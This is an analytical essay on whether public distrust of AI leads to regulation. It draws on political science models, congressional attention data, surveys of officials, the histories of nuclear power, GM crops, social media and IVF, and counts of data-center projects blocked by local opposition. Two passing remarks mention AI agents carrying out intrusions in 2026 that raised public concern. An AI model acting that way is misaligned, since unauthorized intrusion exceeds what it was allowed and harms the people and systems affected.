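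Enns concludes that the data give no reason to think policymakers ignore average citizens. He found that proposals were more likely to become law when affluent people liked them better than others did, but he doubts this amounts to political influence. Gelman, a statistician, accepted the criticism of the method but wondered how much it changed the political conclusion, since nobody in the dispute had measured the influence of very rich people. The "affluent" in this research were well-paid professionals with household incomes of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, very few of whom could finance a super PAC.

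For AI, the finding on interest groups matters more than the argument about income, and neither objection does much to weaken it. AI developers and their investors are well organized, but so are some of their opponents. Gilens and Page scored the balance between the sides with a formula that, if every group holds its position strongly, is

ln(groups in favor + 1) − ln(groups opposed + 1)

With five groups opposed and none in favor, the score is ln 1 − ln 6 = −1.79. If two groups support the policy, the score becomes ln 3 − ln 6 = −0.69, so two allies offset about 60% of the disadvantage against five opponents. This result depends on Gilens and Page's assumption that each extra group matters less than the one before. If that assumption is roughly true, a public that wants AI regulation gains a lot from the support of even a few powerful organizations.

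The same data also show a bias toward existing policy. Even proposals with very broad support failed about half the time, whichever income group supported them. In Congress, this bias favors AI developers because federal law restricts them very little. It works against them when they want a change, such as the proposed moratorium on state AI laws or the rezoning of land for a data center. The bias might be weaker in parliamentary systems, where a government with a majority can usually pass its own bills.

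### The thermostat model

A thermostat calls for heat when a room is colder than its setting and stops when the room warms up. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien proposed that the public treats policy in a similar way. People may not know how much regulation they want in any exact sense, but they can tell a pollster whether they want more or less than they have now. Wlezien's equation is

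R = P* − P

where P* is the public's preferred level of policy, P is the actual level, and R is the "relative preference", meaning how much more policy people want.

Suppose we could measure AI regulation on a scale from 0 to 10. If the public's preferred level is 7 and the actual level is 4, R is 7 − 4 = 3. If the government then raises regulation to 6, R falls to 1. The public still prefers 7, but its demand for more regulation has fallen by two-thirds.

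If the government deregulates against the public's wishes, cutting P from 4 to 2, R rises from 3 to 5. More people will tell pollsters they want regulation, and they will want it more strongly, even if nobody has changed their mind about AI. This supports the warning that demand for regulation grows when governments neglect it, though the model gives no reason to think the eventual law will be bad.

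The model also does not imply that a government will act on the demand. If a government closed half of the gap every year, an R of 3 would fall to 1.5 after one year and 0.75 after two. If it closed only a tenth each year, R would still be about 2.4 after two years. Salience probably affects how quickly the gap closes, because politicians have less to fear from a gap that few voters care about.

Researchers have found that the public responds like a thermostat in several countries, wanting less of a policy after the government provides more of it. The response is much the same across income and education groups. It also suggests that people don't simply adopt their leaders' views, since a new policy should then make them want more of it.

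Most polls on AI measure R, because they ask whether people want more regulation or whether the government is doing too little. A rising figure can therefore mean that people want stricter rules than they used to, or that the rules have become weaker. AI regulation can weaken in practice without anyone repealing a law, because rules written for one generation of models may cover less of what the next generation can do.

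Recent American polls fit the model only partly. The many AI laws that states passed in the first half of 2026 should have reduced demand for regulation, but Navigator Research found that demand rose over the year. People may have noticed the administration's attempts to override state laws more than the laws themselves, or the intrusions by AI agents may have raised the level of regulation they wanted. Most people may also never have heard of the laws. The model depends on voters noticing when policy changes, and those who pay little attention to AI policy may not.

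The model partly supports Leicht's advice that companies should accept moderate rules early. A law that moved regulation from 4 to 6 would remove most of the pressure for a harsher one, at least until P* rose again. Voluntary promises by companies might not have this effect, because the public could reasonably decide that they don't count as regulation. By the same reasoning, people who want strict rules have cause to be wary of a weak law, since it could satisfy much of the public's demand for regulation.

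### Whether Congress follows public attention to AI

*Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) directly tested whether public interest in AI influences American politicians. The data cover January 2017 to December 2019 and include about 4.9 million Twitter (now X) posts with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles that mentioned artificial intelligence.

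Schiff used lists of keywords to identify posts and articles that framed AI in terms of innovation and the economy, ethics and social harm, or competition with other countries. A post could fit more than one category. Schiff then counted the posts and articles for each week and analyzed the counts with ARIMA, a type of regression that accounts for the trend and momentum in each series. Otherwise, any two series that were both growing would seem connected.

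The table gives the increase in Congress's posts in weeks when public posting was one standard deviation higher, which is a fairly large but not unusual rise:

| How posts framed AI | Usual number of posts by Congress per week | Increase | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any framing | 6.7 | 22% | Yes |
| Innovation | 2.3 | 20% | Yes |
| Ethics | 2.0 | 13% | No |
| Competition | 0.8 | 4% | No |

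Public attention predicted attention in Congress, but only for AI in general and for its economic side. Congress showed little sign of influencing the public, since more posting by Congress went with an increase of only 2% in public posting. Schiff got similar results from a second model, which analyzed the public, Congress and the newspaper together and looked for effects one or two weeks later. There, public attention explained about 9% or 10% of the variation in Congress's attention.

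The study is only weak evidence against the hope that public worry will lead to regulation. Congress seemed to follow the public when people were excited about AI's economic potential, and the study detected no such influence when they raised ethical concerns. But there were only two posts a week about ethics, so that estimate is very imprecise. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a plausible range from a 5% decrease to a 31% increase, which easily includes the 20% increase found for innovation. The study therefore does not show that ethical concerns had no influence.

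The #AI hashtag is also a poor stand-in for the public. People who used it in 2018 probably included many engineers, investors and marketers, and only about one post in 20 mentioned ethics. Over the three years, the share of AI posts mentioning ethics rose from almost zero to about half among members of Congress, but only to about 8% among posts using the hashtag. The members must have picked up much of their interest in ethics elsewhere, perhaps from researchers, campaigners or the press.

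*Who Leads?* (Barberá et al., 2019) used similar methods on 100 political topics and, as Schiff reports, did not find that the general public led Congress. It did find that people who follow politics closely and supporters of a politician's own party had a modest influence. The two studies may agree more than they appear to, because people who posted about AI in 2018 were paying unusually close attention to it.

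Schiff's data end three years before the release of ChatGPT. At that time, AI was a specialist subject and members of Congress barely mentioned it. Far more people now have opinions about AI, and more of those opinions are negative. The study also measures what politicians talked about, not what they did. A member of Congress who posts about AI because constituents do may still vote against what those constituents want.

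### What local officials think

Policy can match public opinion without public pressure, because politicians may already agree with their voters. In that case, low salience matters less. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports two surveys of elected officials from counties, cities and townships, with 524 respondents in the spring of 2022 and 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

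| Agreed that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

Public concern about AI jumped, and over roughly the same period the share of people who expected its long-term effects to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

Politicians and voters were probably both reacting to ChatGPT and the news about it, rather than politicians responding to voters. Officials use the same products and read the same headlines as everyone else. For people who want regulation, the cause may not matter much, since a council member who is personally worried about AI needs less persuading.

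The officials were much less sure that they could do anything about it. Only 30% felt well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. Many local governments have since had to decide on data centers, although officials surveyed in 2023 might not have considered zoning a decision about AI.

Officials who supported regulation in general could still disagree about particular policies. In the two surveys combined, 80% of officials favored stricter data privacy rules and 72% favored rules to make AI systems safe, robust and fair, but 58% opposed a universal basic income as a response to AI. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about AI's effects but differed more over what to do about them.

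### Which conditions AI meets

American opinion on AI has two of the features that accompanied policy change in these studies. A lopsided majority favors more regulation, and the shift toward concern between 2022 and 2023 was large and has lasted. Page and Shapiro found that policy was most likely to follow large, lasting shifts in opinion.

The main condition that AI does not yet meet is salience, since very few people name it as the country's most important problem. Barberá and colleagues describe earlier research which found that Congress tended to hold more hearings on an issue when more people named it in answer to that question. AI has risen rapidly on Navigator's list of priorities, but nobody knows whether that will continue.

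The public's demand for "more regulation" of AI is also vague, whereas most of these studies test whether people got a specific policy, such as a tax cut or a new benefit. Legislators could satisfy that demand with almost any bill, and few voters could tell a strict law from a mild one. If Culpepper is right about quiet politics, organized interests would then have most of the influence over the details.

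Federal AI regulation has broad public support, but most voters give it low priority, its opponents are well funded, and the political system makes any change difficult. Past experience suggests that public support improves its chances of passing, but only to about even. Residents who oppose a data center that needs rezoning are in a much better position, because they want something specific, are likely to care about it, and win if the council does nothing.

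## What happened to earlier technologies the public distrusted

Statistical studies of which policies passed are limited evidence of what happens to a whole industry, which can shrink without any law against it or keep growing under regulation. So people on both sides of the AI dispute turn to history. According to an article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, the antinuclear movement of the 1970s "effectively destroyed civilian nuclear power in America". Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* opens with a monk who campaigned against the printing press in Venice in the 1470s and argues that people who oppose a new technology rarely win.

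### Nuclear power in the United States

Americans worried about reactor accidents, radioactive waste and living near a plant. Nuclear power had also never fully escaped its military origins, according to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*. On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident did not appear to harm anyone's health, but it came about two weeks after the release of *The China Syndrome*, a film about a nuclear accident.

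Resources for the Future's *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island* reviews more than 40 polls taken in the months after the accident. In the Harris poll, supporters of building more nuclear plants led opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident and were almost level with them just after it. Their lead recovered to 19 points by August, vanished in the autumn when an official commission reported on the accident, and was 12 points in January 1980. No poll found more than about 20% in favor of closing every plant.

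Before the accident, people had already turned against having a plant nearby. In October 1978, Harris found 56% opposed to one in their own community and 35% in favor, a sharp reversal from previous years. The accident hardly changed those figures.

Even with 26 years of polls, it is hard to say which event turned Americans against nuclear power. Eugene Rosa, a sociologist who tracked these polls for decades, wrote that Americans were ambivalent after Three Mile Island and that the much worse accident at Chernobyl in 1986 produced a lasting majority against nuclear power. His *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* reports that by March 1999, 60% opposed building more plants and 26% were in favor. But IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic concerns fuel nuclear support* reports from Rosa's data that opposition had already grown strongly in the early 1980s, during the buildup of nuclear weapons in Europe,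 and that Chernobyl had little effect.

The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its safety rules after Three Mile Island. But the utilities decided how many reactors to order and which to cancel, and the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* records what they did:

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Reactors operable at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
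| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 55 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 57 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 70 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 69 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 78 |
| 1990 | 0 | 1 | 112 |

U.S. reactor orders collapsed between 1973 and 1975, years before the Three Mile Island accident, when most Americans with an opinion still wanted more plants. Utilities eventually cancelled 124 orders, 53 of them by the end of 1978. No utility ordered a reactor between 1979 and 2003.

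The number of working reactors kept rising because utilities finished many of the plants they had started. Nuclear power's share of US electricity grew from 11% in 1979 to 19% in 1990, even as Americans turned against the technology.

The missing orders seem to have mostly economic causes. *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (Koomey and Hultman, 2011) starts with demand. Electricity use grew by about 7% a year from around 1960 until the early 1970s, then by about 3% a year from the late 1970s. Over ten years, 7% annual growth raises demand by 97%, while 3% raises it by 34%. Utilities that had planned for the faster rate ended up with too many power stations. They normally aim for 15 to 20% more capacity than peak demand, but by 1975 they had 35% more.

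Interest rates also peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981, which is ruinous for a project that takes many years to build before it earns anything. Many builders had started work with as little as 10% of the design complete. A 1978 law let independent companies compete to supply power, so investors began to bear the risk of cost overruns that utilities used to pass on to customers. Koomey and Hultman conclude that these and other pressures, including the industry's loss of credibility, together did more than the accident to prevent new orders. France, Germany and Britain had delays and rising costs without any comparable accident.

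The Breakthrough Institute's *The Double Symbolism of the Three Mile Island Restart* takes the opposing view. It dates the country's turn away from nuclear energy to the accident and blames the rules that followed for soaring costs at plants under construction. It may be right about those plants, and Koomey and Hultman accept that the rules added some cost and delay. But neither the accident nor the rules can explain why orders for new plants had dried up four years before the accident.

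Another objection is that opposition and cost were not separate causes. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with more pro-environmental politics, while coal plants did not. At the time, environmentalists were campaigning against nuclear power, and some preferred coal. If hearings, lawsuits and redesigns made reactors more expensive, then political opposition caused part of their recorded cost. The finding is a correlation, so it does not show how large that part was.

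Organized rivals can also use public fear. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, found that nuclear power grew more slowly worldwide after Chernobyl, mainly because of a slowdown in democracies. In the United States, fossil fuel companies gave more to congressional candidates after the accident, and members who received their money cast more votes against nuclear power. In Britain, members of Parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power, but no more likely to speak about other threats to public safety.

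Makarin and colleagues also partly support the warning that backlash produces bad policy. Because democracies built few new reactors, operators kept old ones running past their planned retirement, and old reactors have more accidents. The researchers estimate that the extra air pollution from fossil fuels shortened lives worldwide by a total of 318 million years, though they warn against taking the figure literally. The American share, 141 million years, looks especially doubtful because American utilities had stopped ordering reactors eight years before Chernobyl.

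Public opinion of nuclear energy has since recovered without reviving the industry. In 2025, 61% of Americans favored it, according to Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* But the estimated cost of two new reactors in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion, and in a later Gallup poll, 53% of Americans said they would oppose a nuclear plant in their area.

### Genetically modified crops in the European Union

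Genetically modified (GM) crops contain genes that scientists have altered or added, for example to help a plant resist insects. The public hardly noticed the technology in the 1980s. European critics later feared that the crops would poison people or damage ecosystems, and many people found them unnatural.

The change came quickly. *Go Mobilize*, an essay written in 2023 by a researcher who has taken part in AI protests, draws on a survey of six historians and 70 to 80 hours of reading. According to *Go Mobilize*, opposition to GM crops rose as follows between 1996 and 1999:

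| Country | 1996 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Greece | 51% | 81% |
| France | 46% | 65% |
| Britain | 33% | 51% |

The first shipments of GM crops reached Europe in March 1996, during the crisis over bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"). In February 1997, scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep. No GM crop had caused a disaster, and neither BSE nor cloning had any logical connection to GM food, but newspapers covered the crops more often and more negatively. Campaigners who had been organizing since the 1980s were ready to take advantage.

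The European Commission has polled Europeans on biotechnology in its Eurobarometer surveys since 1991. Optimism about biotechnology in general reached a low of 41% in 1999 and then recovered, according to CORDIS's *Europeans becoming more optimistic about biotechnology, survey finds*. *Climate change for biotechnology* (Gaskell, Allum and colleagues, 2003) found that British opposition to the use of biotechnology in food and farming also eased after 1999.

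Public opinion in Europe as a whole remained against GM food. The European Commission's *Europeans and Biotechnology in 2010* (2010) surveyed 30,800 people in 32 countries. Opponents of GM food outnumbered supporters by three to one on average, and no country had a majority in favor, according to a summary on Nanowerk. People worried most about safety, and many saw no benefit.

National governments acted first. In 1997, several of them banned genetically modified (GM) crops that the European Union had already approved. Between March 1998 and the spring of 1999, the major supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products under pressure from campaigners. In June 1999, five countries refused to approve any new GM crops, which was enough to block approvals for the whole Union. *Go Mobilize* dates the halt to 1999–2002, while other histories date its end to 2004.

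Having different rules in each country did not help the industry in the end. Companies supported a single set of European rules, but the strictest countries could block any weak standard, so the common rules were strict. American AI developers who want a single federal law to replace state laws face a similar risk, though Congress can override a strict state more easily than Brussels could override France.

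The backlash has had a lasting effect on European farming, but it has restricted trade in GM products less. By 2018, European farmers were growing less than 100,000 hectares of GM crops a year, compared with more than 70 million in the United States. But the European Union never banned GM products altogether, and a reader of a companion essay, *Efficacy of AI Activism*, pointed out that Europe still imports many of them.

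The GM seed industry had plenty of money. Its worldwide sales grew from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999, and Monsanto, one of the largest sellers, spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998. Protests against the industry were small, and *Go Mobilize* found none in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people.

Food scares help explain why Europeans reacted so strongly. In their 2010 survey report, Gaskell, Stares and colleagues trace the decade's loss of confidence in technology and its regulators to BSE and contaminated blood, among other things. Because officials had been wrong about beef, they could not easily reassure people about maize. Political institutions mattered too. Green parties sat in the French and German governments, while in the United States the Food and Drug Administration, which was less responsive to public opinion, made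 much of the decision. Europeans may also be more cautious in general, but *Go Mobilize* suggests that people exaggerate this difference.

Consumers also gave up little by rejecting GM food. GM crops made food slightly cheaper at best, and shoppers could buy the ordinary version from the same shelf. The public supported similar genetic technology much more in medicine, where patients could see the benefits.

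### Social media

Distrust of social media grew after the 2016 US presidential election, at first because of Russian propaganda and false news. In 2018, newspapers revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Later, many parents and politicians became more concerned about social media's effects on children's mental health.

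People kept using social media. Facebook had about 1.9 billion monthly users at the end of 2016 and about 3.1 billion at the end of 2023. Congress questioned social media executives repeatedly but passed no general privacy law in those years. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for a bill on children's online safety, but the House did not vote on it before the session ended. For most of a decade, then, public hostility did little harm to social media companies in the United States.

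Australia went much further, and in December 2025 became the first country to ban children under 16 from having social media accounts. A year later Meta reported that it had removed 1,536,000 Australian accounts from Facebook and Instagram, according to The Straits Times' *Meta says Australia social media ban hit 1.5 million teen accounts* (2026). That is a large number for Australia, but even if all of them had been Facebook accounts, they would have been only about 0.05% of Facebook's monthly users worldwide.

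The ban has changed children's behavior less than the number of removed accounts suggests. Australia's internet regulator, eSafety, surveyed children aged 10 to 15 just before the ban took effect and again a few months after. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, according to EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026), but 81.5% had still used a restricted platform in the previous four weeks, so at least 39% did so without their own account.

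Asharq Al-Awsat's *Most Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports that most of the teenagers were also using social media as often as before, and that their parents now knew less about their use. The regulator blamed the companies for failing to check ages effectively. *Australia's teen social media ban works on paper, less so in practice* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that another study, six months into the ban, found 85% of children aged 12 to 15 still on social media, and that the government wanted tougher enforcement. iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports that the government has defended the ban by comparing it to a minimum drinking age. Teenagers also get around drinking laws, and few people think those laws should be repealed for that reason.

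This history fits the reform cycle that Darrell West described for Brookings, but it only partly supports the prediction that neglected distrust later leads to bad policy. The Australian law came late, has so far protected few children, and has not seriously damaged the industry. The companies' legal position could still change, because Reddit has challenged the law in Australia's highest court and other governments are watching the law closely.

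Several things besides public opinion probably shaped the outcome. A person who leaves a social network loses contact with everyone who stays, so disapproval alone seldom makes people quit. American courts protect speech strongly, which makes age limits harder to defend. Australia's ban mostly affected American companies, so Australian politicians risked few local jobs. The ban also left adults, who vote, free to use the platforms as before.

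### In vitro fertilization

People who expect fears of AI to fade often cite in vitro fertilization (IVF), in which doctors fertilize an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the uterus. When Louise Brown, the first baby conceived this way, was born in England in July 1978, religious leaders questioned whether the procedure was moral, and some doctors doubted that it could produce a normal baby. The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR* argues that the public grew calmer as success rates improved and the treatment became common.

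Most Americans, however, were never hostile to IVF. Gallup interviewed 2,684 adults within two weeks of the birth and found 60% in favor and 28% opposed, according to Kiefer's *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization*. Fifty-three percent said they would use it if they could not otherwise have a child. The question mentioned a reason for each answer, which may have influenced people, but a majority willing to undergo a new medical procedure does not suggest a frightened public. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy birthday Louise* accuses commentators of rewriting this history to suggest that people will also get used to cloning and "designer babies."

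Support for IVF started high and grew further. In Australia, approval of IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77% in 1981 to 86% in 2001, according to *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*. Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* reports that 82% of Americans called IVF morally acceptable in 2024.

The hostility that faded was a minority view, and the reasons it faded are fairly clear. Every healthy baby was evidence against the fear that IVF would produce abnormal ones. Infertile couples gained something they badly wanted and often could not get any other way, and nobody else had to use IVF or lost a job because of it. The moral objection, which did not depend on whether the babies were healthy, has persisted more. In the same 2024 survey, Americans were split 49% to 43% on whether it is moral to destroy frozen embryos left over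 from treatment, and earlier that year Alabama's supreme court ruled that embryos count as children under state law.

IVF is therefore a poor precedent for a technology that most people already dislike. It may be a better guide to which fears of AI will fade. Good experiences with AI could change the minds of people who expect it to give dangerous medical advice, but would do less to persuade someone who thinks machines should never make certain decisions.

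### Why these cases prove little by themselves

People remember nuclear power and GM crops because the fights were large and the outcomes were dramatic. A technology that opponents stopped early may be forgotten, or may look in hindsight as if it would have failed anyway. A reader raised this problem with *Efficacy of AI Activism*, and its author agreed. Examples such as the printing press have the opposite bias, because technologies that succeeded despite opposition are well known.

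The possible causes also outnumber the cases. Even if only four features mattered, each either present or absent, they could combine in 16 ways, and the four technologies here can illustrate at most four of those. Several explanations will fit the cases equally well, so a writer can choose whichever one supports a preferred conclusion about AI.

How much a technology appears to have suffered also depends on the measure. Nuclear power looks finished by 1979 if one counts American reactor orders, but it appears to have flourished until 1990 if one counts working reactors. Similarly, social media companies look unaffected if one counts their users, but less so if one considers Australia's laws.

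*Efficacy of AI Activism* estimates that protest raised the probability of Europe's halt on GM approvals by 30 to 50 percentage points, and that of Germany's decision to phase out nuclear power by 10 to 30 points. These are informed guesses, mostly based on a few hours of reading per case. The first version made the basic error of assuming that if an event happened, the protests had made it certain. The author corrected this after a reader objected. The estimates are still useful because they show that even a sympathetic researcher gives protest no more than about half the credit for its best-known success against a new crop.

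### Which features AI shares

Whether a technology needed government permission seems to have made the clearest difference. A reactor required a construction permit and an operating license, and a GM crop required approval from governments that could refuse. A social media company could add a billion users without government approval, so its opponents needed a new law to stop it. AI falls between these cases because American developers can generally release a model without a federal license but need permits for data centers. The need for those permits is why Morgan Stanley analysts called public pushback "a binding constraint" in the making, as Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) reports.

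Visible accidents mattered less than people tend to assume. Orders for nuclear reactors collapsed without one, and Europeans turned against GM crops after an unrelated scandal about beef. *Go Mobilize* chose GM crops as a comparison for AI partly because neither technology had produced anything like the Fukushima nuclear disaster. The intrusions by AI agents in 2026 have somewhat weakened that parallel. But if a food scare could turn people against GM crops, AI companies might also suffer from a scandal that starts elsewhere, such as a bank failure or a misuse of government data.

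Substitutes made it easier to reject nuclear power and genetically modified food. Utilities could burn coal, and supermarkets could buy ordinary soya. AI's substitutes are less clear. An accounting firm could rehire people, at a price, but a user who boycotts one chatbot will probably move to another. *Go Mobilize* doubts that consumer campaigns could stop AI development in any case, because AI developers care less about short-term profit than biotechnology firms did.

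AI also gives its users benefits they notice, which GM food did not. *Go Mobilize* concedes this, but restrictions could still apply only to future models and leave current ones in use. With nuclear power, Americans went on using existing reactors for decades while utilities ordered no new ones. Popular products may protect an AI company's current revenue much better than they protect its plans for the next model.

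Some differences between AI and these earlier technologies favor developers. A commenter on *Efficacy of AI Activism* argued that AI is "more like railroads", because none of the technologies in the essay was backed by companies able to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying or seemed as important to national competitiveness. The author replied that Sweden gave up nuclear weapons even though some of its politicians considered them vital to national security, and that extending the lives of Germany's reactors would have been worth about €73 billion to their owners. These examples show that countries sometimes reject a technology despite financial or security interests, but the commenter is surely right that both interests favor AI more strongly than they favored herbicide-resistant beans.

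Other differences favor AI's opponents. In a reply published by Transformer, a reader pointed out that AI threatens lawyers, academics, designers and doctors, who have far more influence over policy and the press than textile workers or medieval scribes had. These professions could do what coal interests did after Chernobyl and, for their own reasons, turn general fear into specific restrictions. Bar associations and medical boards are already organized, as fossil fuel companies and miners' unions were when the reactor exploded.

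In 2023, *Go Mobilize* argued that the main obstacle to a pause in AI development was a lack of political allies, since few policymakers took extinction seriously and it was unclear whether any supported stopping. European campaigners against GM crops, by contrast, had allies inside governments. By late 2026, American opponents of AI had allies too, including Senator Sanders and New York's governor, but these politicians proposed halting the construction of data centers rather than the development of AI itself.

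## Local opposition to data centers

A data center needs land, a large supply of electricity, usually water for cooling, and in most cases a local government's approval. These needs give ordinary people more chances to refuse than any other part of the AI business does, so if public hostility slows AI anywhere, the effect should appear first in data center construction.

The industry is also moving into places that have never had to decide whether to allow a data center. Pew found that 87% of existing data centers are in urban areas but two-thirds of planned ones are in rural areas, according to Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*. A large campus can use as much electricity as a mid-size city, which is a much bigger change for a farming county than for a suburb with many offices and warehouses.

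### How many people object

In March 2026, Gallup asked Americans about data centers for the first time. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% opposed building them locally, including 48% who were strongly opposed, while 7% were strongly in favor. Fewer respondents, 53%, opposed a local nuclear plant, and that figure has never risen above 63% since Gallup began asking in 2001.

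Later polls found similar opposition. In August, 75% of registered voters in a Heatmap Pro poll opposed a data center near where they live, a swing of 33 points in a year, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). The share who would strongly support one fell from 13% to 4% over the same year, TechRadar (2026) reported. In the October Ipsos poll, about two-thirds opposed new data centers anywhere in the United States, and an even larger share opposed them in their own communities, ABC News reported.

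The exception is a May survey of 6,872 registered voters by Milltown Partners, a communications firm that advises leading AI companies. It found that 38% would support a data center near their home and 34% would oppose one. The remaining 28% took neither side, which explains some of the difference from Gallup. But even if all of them had opposed one, opposition would have reached only 62%, still below Gallup's figure. Gallup's question specified data centers for artificial intelligence, which may have made some people more likely to object. Milltown recruited its respondents from online panels and oversampled five states with current projects, so Gallup's figure probably better reflects national opinion.

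Milltown's clients might welcome that result, but the same survey also found one they would not, with 49% supporting a moratorium on building new data centers and 16% opposing one. Some people who would accept a data center near their home must therefore support a moratorium, or at least not oppose one.

The survey's most quoted finding is that only 8% of people who oppose data centers know of one near their home. Axios presents this as a sign that data centers have become a stand-in for anger about AI. By itself, the figure shows very little, because opponents seem about as likely to live near a data center as anyone else. Fortune (2026) reported that 8% of all Americans say they know for sure that one is near their home. Pew's evidence is more informative. It found that living near an existing or planned data center makes little difference to people's views, which suggests that the experience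 has neither reassured nor alarmed neighbors very much.

In CLOSUP's survey of local officials in Michigan, *Residents support for new development of large-scale data center in jurisdiction*, 74% thought most of their residents would oppose a large data center in or near the community, and 2% thought most would support it. Council members who believe their residents are opposed could vote against a data center without seeing a poll.

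### Counting the projects

Several organizations count data center projects affected by local opposition, but they count different outcomes. Data Center Watch, run by the AI research firm 10a Labs, counts projects "blocked or delayed" by local opposition. Heatmap Pro, the market intelligence service of the news site Heatmap, surveys public officials, regulatory filings and local media to count projects that developers canceled after local opposition. According to *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026), a third tracker, Relae, counts projects that stopped because of community pushback.

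The 2026 figures come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), and Heatmap's *Local Opposition to Data Centers Explodes in 2026* (2026) and *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). The 2025 figures come from Fortune (2026), which reports Data Center Watch's totals, and Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026), which reports Heatmap Pro's totals.

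| Tracker | Period | What it counted | Projects | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | 2025 | Canceled | 25 | Under $130 billion |
| Heatmap Pro | January–March 2026 | Canceled | 20 | $41.7 billion |
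| Heatmap Pro | July–September 2026 | Canceled | Not given | About $130 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Stopped | 16 | $64 billion |

Cancellations are clearly rising. Heatmap Pro counted two in 2023, six in 2024, and more than eight in the first three months of 2026. Relae counted 16, up from seven in the same quarter of 2025. But the size of the losses is much less certain, since Heatmap Pro's total for the third quarter is twice Relae's.

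Totals that combine blocked and delayed projects can greatly overstate developers' losses. Suppose ten counties each postpone a decision on a $1 billion project by one month. A tracker could report $10 billion "blocked or delayed", although the combined delay is ten project-months, less than a one-year delay to a single project. An early Data Center Watch report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, separated the two categories, with delays accounting for $46 billion, or 72% of the total. Readers easily lose this distinction, and The Next Web's *Grassroots opposition blocked $130 billion in US data center projects* (2026) dropped "delayed" from its headline.

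Announced project values can overstate the investment lost when a project is cancelled. A developer seeking a county's permission has a reason to quote a high figure, often preceded by "up to." The figure may include equipment that the company can still buy and install elsewhere. If a company proposes the same campus in three counties and builds it in one, a tracker could record two cancellations even though the country lost no investment.

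Heatmap considers its $260 billion total for 2026 a likely undercount because only about 60% of projects disclose a planned investment. It also found that roughly $1 trillion of planned investment now faces sustained or meaningful opposition, and that developers canceled about half of the projects that met local backlash this year.

Heatmap sets the $260 billion in canceled projects beside the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expect to spend on data centers and AI in 2026. The ratio, about a third, overstates the cancellations' share of spending because the $800 billion covers one year, while the $260 billion covers everything developers would have spent until the projects were complete. If that spending would have taken five years on average (an invented figure), the cancellations removed about $52 billion a year, or 6.5% of $800 billion.

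A better comparison is between stopped projects and planned ones. Industrial Info Resources (2026), which tracks industrial construction, counted 3,146 data center projects due to start between 2026 and 2030, worth about $3 trillion. For the same period, 353 projects worth $205 billion had been canceled or put on hold. That is equal to 11% of the planned number but 7% of the planned value, so the stopped projects were worth less on average than the planned ones. In October the firm described construction starts as "still soaring".

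The projects canceled in 2025 were also small relative to expected electricity demand. The 25 that Heatmap Pro counted would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts, while BloombergNEF expects American data centers to need 106 gigawatts by 2035. But cancellations in the first quarter of 2026 came to another 3.5 gigawatts, a rate of 14 gigawatts a year, and the pace has increased since then.

### What happened in particular places

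Monterey Park, a city of about 60,000 people in Los Angeles County, has banned data centers. Unlike a moratorium, the ban has no end date, so a company that wants to build in the area has to look elsewhere or persuade the city to change its mind. The city covers less than eight square miles, so the ban removes very few possible sites, and its main effect on the industry may be as a model for other cities. Of the 16 projects that Relae counted in the third quarter, zoning bans stopped four, local governments formally denied seven, and developers withdrew five.

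A dispute in Florida shows why withdrawals are harder to interpret. Developers proposed the Sentinel Grove Technology Park, later known as Project Jarvis, on old farmland near Port St. Lucie. It would have used up to 1 gigawatt of electricity and brought up to $13.5 billion in investment. The developers expected objections, so they planned their own water facilities and agreed to set the 60-foot buildings far enough back that drivers would not see them. The project still lost a key planning board vote in October 2025.

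The developers did not withdraw until February 2026, after Governor Ron DeSantis had proposed AI regulation in the state legislature. The neighbors, the planning board and the governor may each have contributed to the withdrawal. Heatmap Pro counts the project's full $13.5 billion as canceled after opposition, which is almost a third of the tracker's total for that quarter. One project can therefore change a national figure considerably, even though its value was only an upper limit.

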